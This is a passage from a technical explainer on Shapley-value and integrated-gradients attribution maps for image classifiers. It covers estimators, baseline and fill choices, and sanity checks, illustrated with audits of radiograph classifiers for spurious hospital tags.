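An exact calculation needs the score of every possible set of regions, and $n$ regions form $2^n$ sets. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image were a region, $n$ would be 50,176 and the number of sets would have more than 15,000 digits. Programs therefore group the pixels, either into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour that follow the edges in the image, or into a regular grid. A 4 by 4 grid has 65,536 sets, which a computer can work through. Vision transformers, a type of network that processes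 an image as a sequence of patches, typically divide it into a 14 by 14 grid, and these 196 patches form about $10^{59}$ sets.

Grouping pixels into regions limits what the map can show. If a hospital tag covers 10 of the 256 pixels in a 16 by 16 patch, the map colours the whole patch and cannot separate the tag from the shoulder beside it. A scanner's noise pattern has no region of its own, so its contribution is spread over many regions.

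The grouping also changes how much credit each region receives. Suppose the program cuts the lung into two halves, and either half alone affects the score as much as the whole lung. The tag now adds 0.8 only when it comes before both halves, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0.1 otherwise. Its Shapley value falls from 0.45 to 0.33, although neither the model nor the image has changed. Cutting the lung into more pieces with this property would lower it further. An auditor who compares a tag's credit across images therefore needs to draw the regions the same way each time.

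### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator samples random orders instead of going through all of them. For each order, it starts with every region removed, adds the regions one by one, and runs the model after each addition to record how much the output changes. A region's estimate is the average of its changes over the sampled orders. Sundararajan and colleagues count $n$ model calls per order, so 100 orders of 196 patches take about 19,600 calls.

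Completeness holds however few orders the program samples, because the changes along any single order add up to the full increase in the score. A region that never changes the score also gets exactly zero. The estimates for other regions are correct only on average. In the lung-and-tag example, a single order gives the tag either 0.8 or 0.1, and the estimate from 100 independent orders has a standard error of 0.035.

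Pairing each order with its reverse removes this error from the example, since the tag comes before the lung in one order and after it in the other. Pairing gives exact values for any model in which regions interact only two at a time. It also helps with other models, but interactions among larger groups of regions leave some error. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit on tables of census, business and news data. Reaching a given accuracy took 300 to 1,000 model calls with ordinary sampling of orders and 200 to 500 with paired sampling.

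### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It fits a simple additive model, in which each region that is present adds a fixed amount to the score:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{S} w(S)\Big[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The first sum runs over all sets except the empty one and the full one, and the amounts $\phi_i$ must add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. With these weights, the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values. If we leave out the background, the lung-and-tag example has two sets to fit, the lung alone and the tag alone, with equal weights. The regression minimises $(0.8 - \phi_L)^2 + (0.8 - \phi_T)^2$ while keeping the sum at 0.9, which gives 0.45 for each. The additive model fits poorly, predicting 0.45 for the tag alone when the real score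 is 0.8. An auditor could use this misfit to detect that the regions interact, but KernelSHAP does not normally report it.

Very small and very large sets get the largest weights. With 16 regions, a set of one region gets about 3,400 times the weight of a set of eight, although there are far more sets of eight.

An exact fit still needs all $2^n$ scores, so in practice KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of sets. The estimates still satisfy completeness, because KernelSHAP imposes it as a constraint, and they approach the Shapley values as the sample grows. With a limited sample, however, a region that has no effect can receive some credit. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 model calls per image for its estimates to stabilize with 196 patches. Using the default settings of the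 SHAP software, Jethani and colleagues got noisy maps that failed to pick out the important regions. Specks on such a map may reflect the random choice of sets rather than the classifier. An auditor can check this by rerunning the estimator with different random sets and seeing whether the specks move.

### Estimators of 2025 and 2026

OddSHAP, a recent method from Fumagalli and colleagues, aims to get better estimates from fewer calls. It pairs each set it tests with the set of all remaining regions and uses only the difference between the two scores. It then fits decision trees to these differences to find groups of regions that interact strongly, and adds those groups to the regression. Like KernelSHAP, it satisfies completeness however many calls it makes, and its estimates approach the true values as the number of calls grows.

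They tested OddSHAP on a vision transformer with 16 regions, where they could compute the exact values for comparison. With 1,705 model calls per image, the typical error per region was about 0.011 for sampled orders, 0.006 for an improved version of KernelSHAP, 0.004 for OddSHAP and 0.003 for a rival method called RegressionMSR. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks, though most of them did not involve images. An estimator that assumed no more than four regions interact was among the best on models built from decision trees, but its error on the vision transformer was 0.023. Interactions among five or more regions evidently matter in such networks, so an auditor shouldn't expect the two-way case of the lung and the tag to be typical.

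*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses the sets adaptively. It keeps a statistical model of the scores it has not yet measured, and at each step tests the pair of complementary sets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The calculations between calls take time, but the method beats non-adaptive estimators at equal total time when each call to the classifier takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls are enough. It also estimates the error in each Shapley value, but this relies on the statistical model describing the classifier well.

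The recent study *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* used a less efficient method. It took 50,000 samples to find the key regions of an image, and collecting 1,000 took roughly an hour. The study then added a constant to all the values to remove negative ones. This worked for selecting ten regions, but on an audit map it would credit regions that have no effect and hide those that lower the score.

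### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP arranges the pixels in a tree by cutting the image into two blocks, cutting each block in two, and so on. It then divides the credit for each block among its parts. The SHAP documentation calls the results Owen values, which also come from game theory and are averages over only the orders in which the members of each block stay together. With a balanced tree, the computation needed for an exact result grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

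For the radiograph with the lung cut in two, a tree that keeps the two halves together again gives the tag 0.45 and each half 0.225, while a tree that puts the tag in a block with the nearer half gives the tag 0.275. Both trees satisfy completeness, but symmetry holds only for regions with equivalent places in the tree. The credit given to a spurious feature can therefore change by more than a third depending on where the program cuts the image.

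SHAP's standard cuts run horizontally and vertically, regardless of what the image shows. *ShapBPT*, by Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, instead builds the tree from the image's content. The method starts with single pixels or small regions and merges neighbours until one region covers the whole image. The resulting blocks tend to follow the outlines of objects, so a tag with a sharp edge is more likely to get its own block.

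Even quadratic growth requires too many calls for individual pixels, since the square of 50,176 is about 2.5 billion, so the program has to stop after a limited number. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation, it often leaves credit on whole blocks without dividing them further, which is reasonable for images. The dummy axiom then no longer guarantees that a pixel with no effect gets zero credit, because the pixel shares the credit of its block. A uniformly coloured square on the map may mean only that the program reached its call limit before dividing that block.

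### DeepSHAP and expected gradients

The methods so far need only the classifier's output. DeepSHAP saves time by using the network's internal structure. Lundberg and Lee compute Shapley values separately for small components of a network, such as a single ReLU, and combine them backwards through the layers with a chain rule like the one for gradients. This takes one backward pass for each baseline instead of thousands of model calls.

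Combining the parts in this way treats the network as if it were linear between them. For example, when $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has input (2, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 2 while the sum inside ReLU rises by 3, from −1 to 2. DeepSHAP therefore credits each unit of input with 2/3, which gives 1.33 to $x_1$ and 0.67 to $x_2$. The true Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, so both satisfy completeness, and checking the sum cannot reveal the error. DeepSHAP also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this violation for DeepLIFT, the method from which DeepSHAP takes its chain rule.

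Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, averages IG over many baselines drawn from real data. innsight's *Expected Gradients*, the manual page of a package for the programming language R, gives the formula

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x - x') \times \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\right]$$

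where $x'$ is a random baseline and $\alpha$ a random number between 0 and 1. In each round, the program picks a baseline image, picks a point on the straight line from it to the image, computes one gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between image and baseline. The attributions are the averages over all rounds, and the cost is one gradient per round.

The sum of the attributions approaches the image's score minus the average baseline score only as the number of rounds grows. In the one-input example used for IG, with input 2 and baseline 0, the correct attribution is 1, but a single round gives either 2 or 0 with equal probability. Users can compare the sum with the difference in scores, as they would for IG.

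The method is also called GradSHAP or GradientSHAP, and programs differ in what they compute under these names. Captum's *GradientShap*, from a widely used toolkit for neural networks, adds random noise to the image in every round, so its map describes noisy copies of the image. As rounds are added, the method generally converges to an average of IG maps, rather than to Shapley values as its names can suggest. Captum's documentation justifies the approximation to Shapley values by assuming that the input features are independent and their effects additive, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

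### Learned estimators

FastSHAP trains a second network to produce the attribution map directly. Calculating correct maps for the training images would take too long, so Jethani and colleagues use the KernelSHAP regression as the training objective. In each step, they take a random image, class and set of regions, and adjust the second network so that its attributions for the regions in the set add up more nearly to $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$. After training, a map takes a single pass through this network. They timed several methods on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes:

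| Method | Minutes to explain 1,000 images | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,089.50 | None |
| DeepSHAP | 6.01 | None |
| IG | 0.92 | None |
| FastSHAP | 0.04 | 146.49 |

The training takes as long as explaining about 135 images with KernelSHAP, so it saves time when auditing thousands of radiographs but not when checking a few suspicious ones.

In theory, the second network would give exact Shapley values if completeness were imposed and it had unlimited data and enough flexibility, but a real network has no such guarantee. Spreading any missing credit evenly over the regions can restore completeness, but Jethani and colleagues didn't do this for images. They also couldn't compare their image maps with exact values, so they measured how the classification changed when they removed the highest-ranked regions or kept only those. With the same value function for both methods,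 FastSHAP did better than KernelSHAP when regions were removed and worse when they were kept. Since both methods estimate the same numbers, at least one must have been inaccurate. *FW-Shapley* (2025), a later learned estimator for small images, also relies on this kind of test.

ViT Shapley, the method of Covert and colleagues, applies the idea to vision transformers with 196 patches. It does impose completeness, and its authors estimate that its accuracy matches that of KernelSHAP with about 120,000 calls. They also prove a bound on the average error:

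$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated map, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training objective, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the value it would have with exact Shapley values, and $H_{n-1} = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(n-1)$. For 196 patches, the factor $2H_{n-1}$ is about 11.7, so an excess of 0.0001 in the objective keeps the average error below 0.035. However, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown without the exact values. The bound also applies only to the average over images and classes, so attributions for a tag that appears in one radiograph in a thousand could be badly wrong and barely affect that average. An auditor who finds something odd on a learned map should therefore recompute that image's attributions with an estimator that calls the classifier itself.

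Both learned methods usually compute their value function with a copy of the classifier trained further on partly covered images. Their maps then describe this copy, which may treat a spurious feature differently from the original.

### How IG and Shapley values are related

IG is a kind of Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that economists know it as the Aumann-Shapley method of sharing costs, which extends Shapley's idea to infinitely many participants. We can divide each pixel's change from the baseline to the image into a thousand small steps and apply the steps of all pixels in random order. At any moment, every pixel will typically have completed about the same fraction of its steps, so the image follows nearly the same straight line that IG uses. As the steps become smaller, each pixel's total contribution, averaged over the possible orders, approaches its IG attribution.

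Shapley values can also be written as an integral along a line. If each region is present with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the tag in the radiograph adds 0.8 when the lung is absent and 0.1 when it is present, for an average of $0.8(1-\alpha) + 0.1\alpha$. Averaging this over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives 0.45, the tag's Shapley value. With a black baseline, IG runs the classifier on dimmed versions of the whole image, whereas Shapley methods run it on images with some regions at full brightness and others missing.

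The two methods agree whenever the score is a sum of products and no pixel appears more than once in any product. In the earlier example $F = x_1x_2 + 2x_2$, both give 0.5 to $x_1$ and 2.5 to $x_2$. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a baseline of zeros, IG gives $x_1$ almost all of the score, but the Shapley values are equal because removing either pixel brings the score to zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats the two methods as members of a single class because both satisfy completeness and linearity.

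Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the disagreement between IG and Shapley values with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_2$ is always three times as large as $x_1$, so only changes in $x_1$ affect the minimum, and IG gives $x_1$ the whole increase of 1. With Shapley values, the first pixel added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders gives each pixel one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The function $x_1x_2/3$ equals the minimum for all four combinations of present and absent pixels, so its Shapley values are the same. But IG gives each pixel one half for this function, because IG also depends on the scores between the baseline and the input.

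This difference could matter in an audit. Suppose $x_1$ measures the cloudiness of a lung, $x_2$ measures the strength of a hospital tag, and the classifier's score is the smaller of the two. IG gives the tag zero, although deleting it would lower the score from 1 to 0. The Shapley value of one half shows that the tag matters, but understates that drop.

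## What replaces a removed pixel, and how does the choice change the map?

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so IG and Shapley methods cannot leave one out. They instead compare the image with a substitute, and an auditor can learn little from the map without knowing what that substitute is.

Most users replace removed pixels with black, including in recent work such as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline image that has a score near zero and contains no signal, and they consider black the natural choice for object recognition. They also accept random noise, but expect black to show edges more cleanly. They warn that a low score is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope almost invisibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, and traces of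 that altered photograph could then show up in the map.

### Why black pixels get no credit

With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula is zero for every black pixel, which is why the black jets in Salek and Enguehard's example received no attribution. A black region's Shapley value is also zero if removed pixels are filled with black, because the fill leaves the image unchanged and the region's marginal contribution is zero in every order.

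*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, and that any other single-colour baseline causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

For an auditor, the blind spot matters most when the spurious feature is dark. Doctors sometimes mark a skin lesion with ink before photographing it. Suppose a network's score for "malignant" is the brightness of the skin around the mark minus the brightness of the ink, so that a strong contrast raises the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the skin has brightness 0.7 and the ink 0, which gives a score of 0.7. A baseline of one plain colour has a score of 0, because skin and ink are equally bright in it. IG and Shapley values agree for this simple score:

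| Plain baseline | Credit for the skin | Credit for the ink |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Skin colour (0.7) | 0 | 0.7 |
| White (1) | −0.3 | 1.0 |

All four maps satisfy completeness, and all four baselines score zero, as recommended, so neither check helps the auditor choose a baseline. With the black baseline, the map shows how the score changes as the whole image brightens from black, and the attribution falls on the healthy skin around the mark, not on the mark itself. With the skin-coloured baseline, the map shows how the score changes as ink appears on bare skin, which is what an auditor needs to know if they suspect the classifier relies on the ink.

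Real ink is not perfectly black. With a brightness of 0.05, it has an attribution of −0.05 against the black baseline, as if it slightly lowered the score. But painting over the ink with skin colour would remove the entire score of 0.65.

A black baseline can also cause false alarms. On a chest radiograph, the air around a collapsed lung is dark and a chest tube is bright, so the map may highlight the tube more than the air even if the network responds to both.

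Programs often subtract the average colour of the training images from a picture before passing it to the network. A baseline of zeros then represents that average colour rather than black, so an auditor should check what the baseline looks like as a picture.

### What other baselines hide

Each alternative to black has its own blind spots and artefacts:

| Baseline | What it can hide | What it can add |
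|---|---|---|
| Black | Dark objects and marks | Emphasis on bright pixels |
| Mean colour | Anything close to the average colour | Emphasis on unusual colours |
| Blurred copy of the image | Large, smooth areas | Emphasis on edges and fine texture |
| Random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise | Speckles that change with each draw |
| Farthest colour | No pixel completely | Effects of an inverted copy of the image |
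| Real images | Whatever they share with the image | Outlines of other images, heat on the background |

A blurred baseline suits small features. The blur blends an ink dot into the surrounding skin, so the dot can receive credit. But a mild blur barely changes the middle of a large coloured sticker, so the map may show only the sticker's rim.

The farthest-colour baseline gives every pixel the permitted value farthest from its own. Sturmfels and colleagues considered it because no pixel can then match the baseline, but object that it contains a lot of information about the original image. In the ink example, the baseline is a white mark on black skin, so the map compares two marked images instead of a marked image with an unmarked one. The baseline's score is −1, and the credits are 0.7 for the skin and 1.0 for the ink.

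Averaging over many random-noise baselines removes the speckles but not necessarily the blind spot. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels, only the average baseline matters, so uniform noise gives the same attributions as mid-grey, 0.2 and 0.5. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried noise centred on the image itself. The average baseline is then the image, so every attribution for a weighted sum averages to zero. Real networks are not weighted sums, so their attributions need not average to zero, but the map mostly shows how the network responds to noise.

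Expected gradients averages IG over many baselines, each of them a real image. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that this often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. The result also depends on which reference images are used. Suppose a hospital tag adds 0.4 to a score whatever else the image contains, and a share $q$ of the reference images have the same tag in the same place. The tag's credit is then $0.4(1-q)$, which is 0.2 if half the references have the tag and zero if they all do, for example because they come from the same hospital. An image without the tag gets $-0.4q$ in the corner where the tag would be, so real references can reveal the effect of a missing feature.

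Altered handwritten digits illustrate this advantage. Sturmfels and colleagues gave every digit a patch in the top left corner whose brightness indicated the label, from black for 0 to white for 9. They removed the patch from the test images and confirmed that their network relied heavily on it. With a black baseline, IG must give the patch zero credit on every picture of a 0. Most training images have brighter patches, so the black patch can receive credit when those images are used as baselines.

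*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes searching for a separate baseline for each image, on the boundary where the network switches between classes. The map then shows which pixel changes switch the prediction from one class to another. But if the baseline still contains the tag unchanged, the tag gets no attribution.

### Tests of baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They replaced the pixels with the highest attributions with the mean colour or a blur and measured how fast the network's score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring. When they replaced a box around each map's centre of mass, all baselines did about equally well and only slightly better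 than random maps. They did not name a best baseline.

The result of a deletion test depends on how the test fills the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods and found that the ranking changed considerably with the fill. They also prove that this happens for a model that is just a weighted sum. IG with a zero baseline is among the best methods when the test sets deleted pixels to zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when the test adds random noise to them. A baseline may therefore rank highly because it resembles the test's fill.

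Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand, so they knew how it worked. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and ignores a background with the value 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. IG failed their test with a black baseline, which looks almost the same as this background, because too much of the attribution fell on pixels that the network ignores. IG passed when the baseline was the true background. This success is hard to repeat with clinical photographs, because they have no background that the auditor knows the network ignores.

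### Images unlike any in the training data

A radiograph with half its regions painted grey is unlike anything in the training data. Training does not prepare the network for such an image, so its score may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary radiographs. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could produce artefacts in Shapley maps, which are computed from mixtures of image and baseline. The same concern applies to IG because, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, the images along its path are not natural either.

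Picard and colleagues tested 11 fills. They measured how much each fill lowered the network's scores, which they took as a sign that it had removed information, and how far the filled images lay from the nearest training image in the network's own features. No fill did well on both measures, and those that removed more information produced images further from the training data. With most fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the whole image was fill. This undermines the idea of a neutral baseline. If a plain grey image gets a probability of 0.6 for "malignant" and the photograph gets 0.7, IG divides only the difference of 0.1 among the pixels.

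One remedy is to compute a baseline for each network by adjusting an image until the last layer's inputs are all zero. This baseline achieved a better balance than the other fills, though the search may not find the best image. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which suggests that no single image can serve as an empty input for all of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar images by comparing two versions of a network, only one of which responded unpredictably to colours it was not built to recognise. For each version, they ranked attribution methods with an insertion test, which restores pixels to an empty image in order of attribution, and compared the ranking with the correct one. The rank correlation was 0.42 without the unpredictable responses and 0.02 with them. For the corresponding deletion test, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The experiment concerns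 tests of attribution maps, but Shapley methods also run the classifier on this kind of partly filled image.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes how a dishonest developer can exploit this weakness by changing a model's outputs only on unnatural inputs. The model stays biased on real inputs, but its Shapley values don't reveal the bias.

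### Should the fill match the rest of the image?

One response to the problem is to fill the gaps with real data, which can be done in two ways. The marginal version takes the missing regions from randomly chosen images, regardless of what remains visible. The conditional version takes them only from images that agree with the visible regions. If $x_S$ stands for the visible regions and $X_{\bar S}$ for the random fill, the value functions are

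$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Pasting in patches from random photographs is a marginal fill. Inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap using the surrounding pixels, approximates a conditional fill.

An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how the results differ. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the lung is cloudy and $x_2$ be 1 if the radiograph has a hospital tag. In the data the two are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores the tag. For a cloudy lung with a tag, the calculation is:

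| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with the lung known | 1 | 1 |
| Value with the tag known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the lung | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the tag | 0 | 0.25 |

The conditional version credits the tag because a tag implies a cloudy lung, which raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1.

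Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to use conditional averages. They argue that an attribution should show what causes the model's output, and that the causes are the numbers fed into the model. Setting one of these numbers by hand does not change the others, even if the patient properties they represent are correlated. The marginal average gives exactly the effect of such an intervention. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation, but in Janzing and colleagues' view the marginal averages are the correct definition.

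*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the axioms. The dummy axiom still holds for the conditional value function, but that function depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature the model ignores can change its value. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and it used only three. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, while Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline gave them none.

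They also identify a problem that is especially severe for images. If no training example shares any feature value with the case being explained, knowing any one feature is enough to identify that case. Every feature then gets the same credit, whatever the model does. Two photographs almost never contain an identical region, so a conditional map needs another model to define plausible fills, and the map depends on that model too.

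Supporters of the conditional version object that marginal fills run the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) cites census records that combine "never married" with "husband". *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye and colleagues, 2020) makes the same objection and develops ways to compute conditional values for general data. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, warns that marginal values are misleading when features depend strongly on each other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that fixed baselines and marginal fills overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics.

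Papers still disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) lists both versions as by far the most popular. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) criticizes both and proposes a causal version that runs the model only on realistic inputs. But when two features always occur together, no realistic input can separate their effects.

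### Which fill suits a search for spurious features?

An audit for shortcuts has to separate such features. The model $f = x_1$ uses only the lung, while a second model, $g = x_2$, uses only the tag. They give the same output for every radiograph in the data, but $g$ would fail at a hospital without tags. The marginal version gives the tag 0 for $f$ and 0.5 for $g$. The conditional version gives it 0.25 for both, because it depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data. Even if lung and tag agree in only 90% of the radiographs, the tag's conditional values are close, at 0.2 for $f$ and 0.3 for $g$.

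With many regions, a conditional fill can make a shortcut almost disappear from the map. Zech and colleagues found that most of the 49 squares of an NIH radiograph were each enough to identify its hospital. Suppose that every square is enough, that each hospital uses its own tag, and that a network responds only to this tag. The first square revealed then lets a perfect conditional fill restore the tag, so that square gets all the credit. Shapley values average over every order, and each square is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/49 of the credit, or about 2%. A marginal fill gives all the credit to the tag.

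Picard and colleagues describe the same problem for inpainting, using a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. The inpainting model puts snow back when the auditor deletes the snow, and adds more when the auditor deletes the animal. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley train a copy of the classifier on partly covered images. This copy carries a similar risk, because it learns to predict the original classifier's output from whatever remains visible.

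The marginal version is therefore the better choice for this purpose, but its patchwork images are unnatural, and the seams may affect the network's output. An auditor who already suspects a feature can reduce this problem by replacing it with a fill that breaks the correlation but keeps the image looking natural, such as skin colour in place of an ink mark.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular feature can compute one map with a black baseline and another with a white one, since no pixel can match both. A region that stands out only in the white-baseline map may be a dark feature that the black baseline hid. The auditor can then paint over the region and rerun the classifier to see whether the prediction depends on it.

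## Do the maps reflect what the model computes?

Painting over a region and rerunning the classifier checks only one part of one map. To judge an attribution method as a whole, researchers ask whether its maps are faithful, meaning that their numbers reflect what the network computes. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the network is right. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, and a map that highlights the boat is wrong even if it looks sensible. Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, so most tests measure faithfulness indirectly, and each relies on its own assumptions.

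### Randomising the network

An attribution map (also called a saliency map) that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each stage, they compared the new maps with the originals. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

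The plain gradient map changed when layers were randomized, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the test because its map stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers were random.

The results for IG were mixed. A junco, a small songbird, was still visible in the IG maps of its photograph after several stages of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also measured similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The IG maps stayed similar to the originals when they ranked pixels by absolute value, but when they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

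Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training labels, but it does no better than chance on new images. Its IG maps had different signs from those of a properly trained network, but the digits were still clearly visible. They warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

### Why the image shows through

An IG map can resemble the input image even when the model's weights are random, because the IG formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $w_i$, IG gives pixel $i$ exactly $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$. With a black baseline, the map is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by the weights, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image.

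Suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of an image's pixels, using unrelated random weights that are as often negative as positive. For a white digit that covers 20% of a black image, both attribution maps are zero on the background and random on the digit. If we rank the pixels by absolute value, the correlation between the maps is 0.98, because both put every digit pixel above every background pixel. If we rank them by signed value, the correlation is zero on average. An auditor who looked at absolute values would see the same digit in both maps, even though the models' weights are unrelated.

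Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map, which makes maps look alike whatever the model's parameters. The multiplication is justified. Relative to a black baseline, a black pixel adds nothing to a weighted sum, so both maps in the example are faithful. But the digit's outline comes from the image, and only the signs and sizes of the numbers inside it depend on the model.

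A network's architecture can also produce outlines, even when the method doesn't multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears on the map, even if the filter is random. A sharp lung outline on an attribution map is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about lungs.

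### Objections to the randomisation test

How much a faithful map changes when the weights are randomized depends on the images, but the test assumes that the map must look very different. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map of a random network may do the same.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network's maps ought to differ from a random network's. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original sanity check, passed this one. The experiments covered only guided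 backpropagation and the plain gradient, but the objection to the original check applies equally to the result for IG.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that noise helps a method pass. Many versions of the test use structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, and count a low value as a success. Binder and colleagues prove that maps whose pixels vary independently produce very low values. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. The gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which favours the plain gradient and, to a lesser degree, IG.

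The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after the randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, ResNet-34, the class scores for ImageNet photographs still correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have exaggerated the change in the model.

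Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their first version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the input upwards. Averaging should reduce differences between methods that are caused by noise, but the largest gap in structural similarity shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so noise explains a small part of it.

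Their second version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered the map's values are before and after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's histogram, which is high when the attributions spread evenly over many values. A positive $q$ means that the map became more disordered, as it should if the random network has nothing orderly to explain. Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on images of digits and clothing, and no method was consistently the best. The measure is limited because a histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave its entropy unchanged.

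A useful map must still depend on the model, but these objections mean that the test can wrongly fail or wrongly pass a method. Even a correct pass shows only that the map changes with the weights, and a map could do that while highlighting the wrong pixels.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Unlike randomisation tests, which change the network and keep the image fixed, the deletion and insertion tests mentioned earlier change the image and keep the network fixed. A deletion curve plots the class score as software removes pixels in order of attribution. A small area under the curve is good because it means the score fell quickly. An insertion curve plots the score as the pixels return, so a large area is good. Both curves test only the order of the pixels, so doubling the largest attribution on a map would make it wrong by a factor of two at that pixel without changing either curve.

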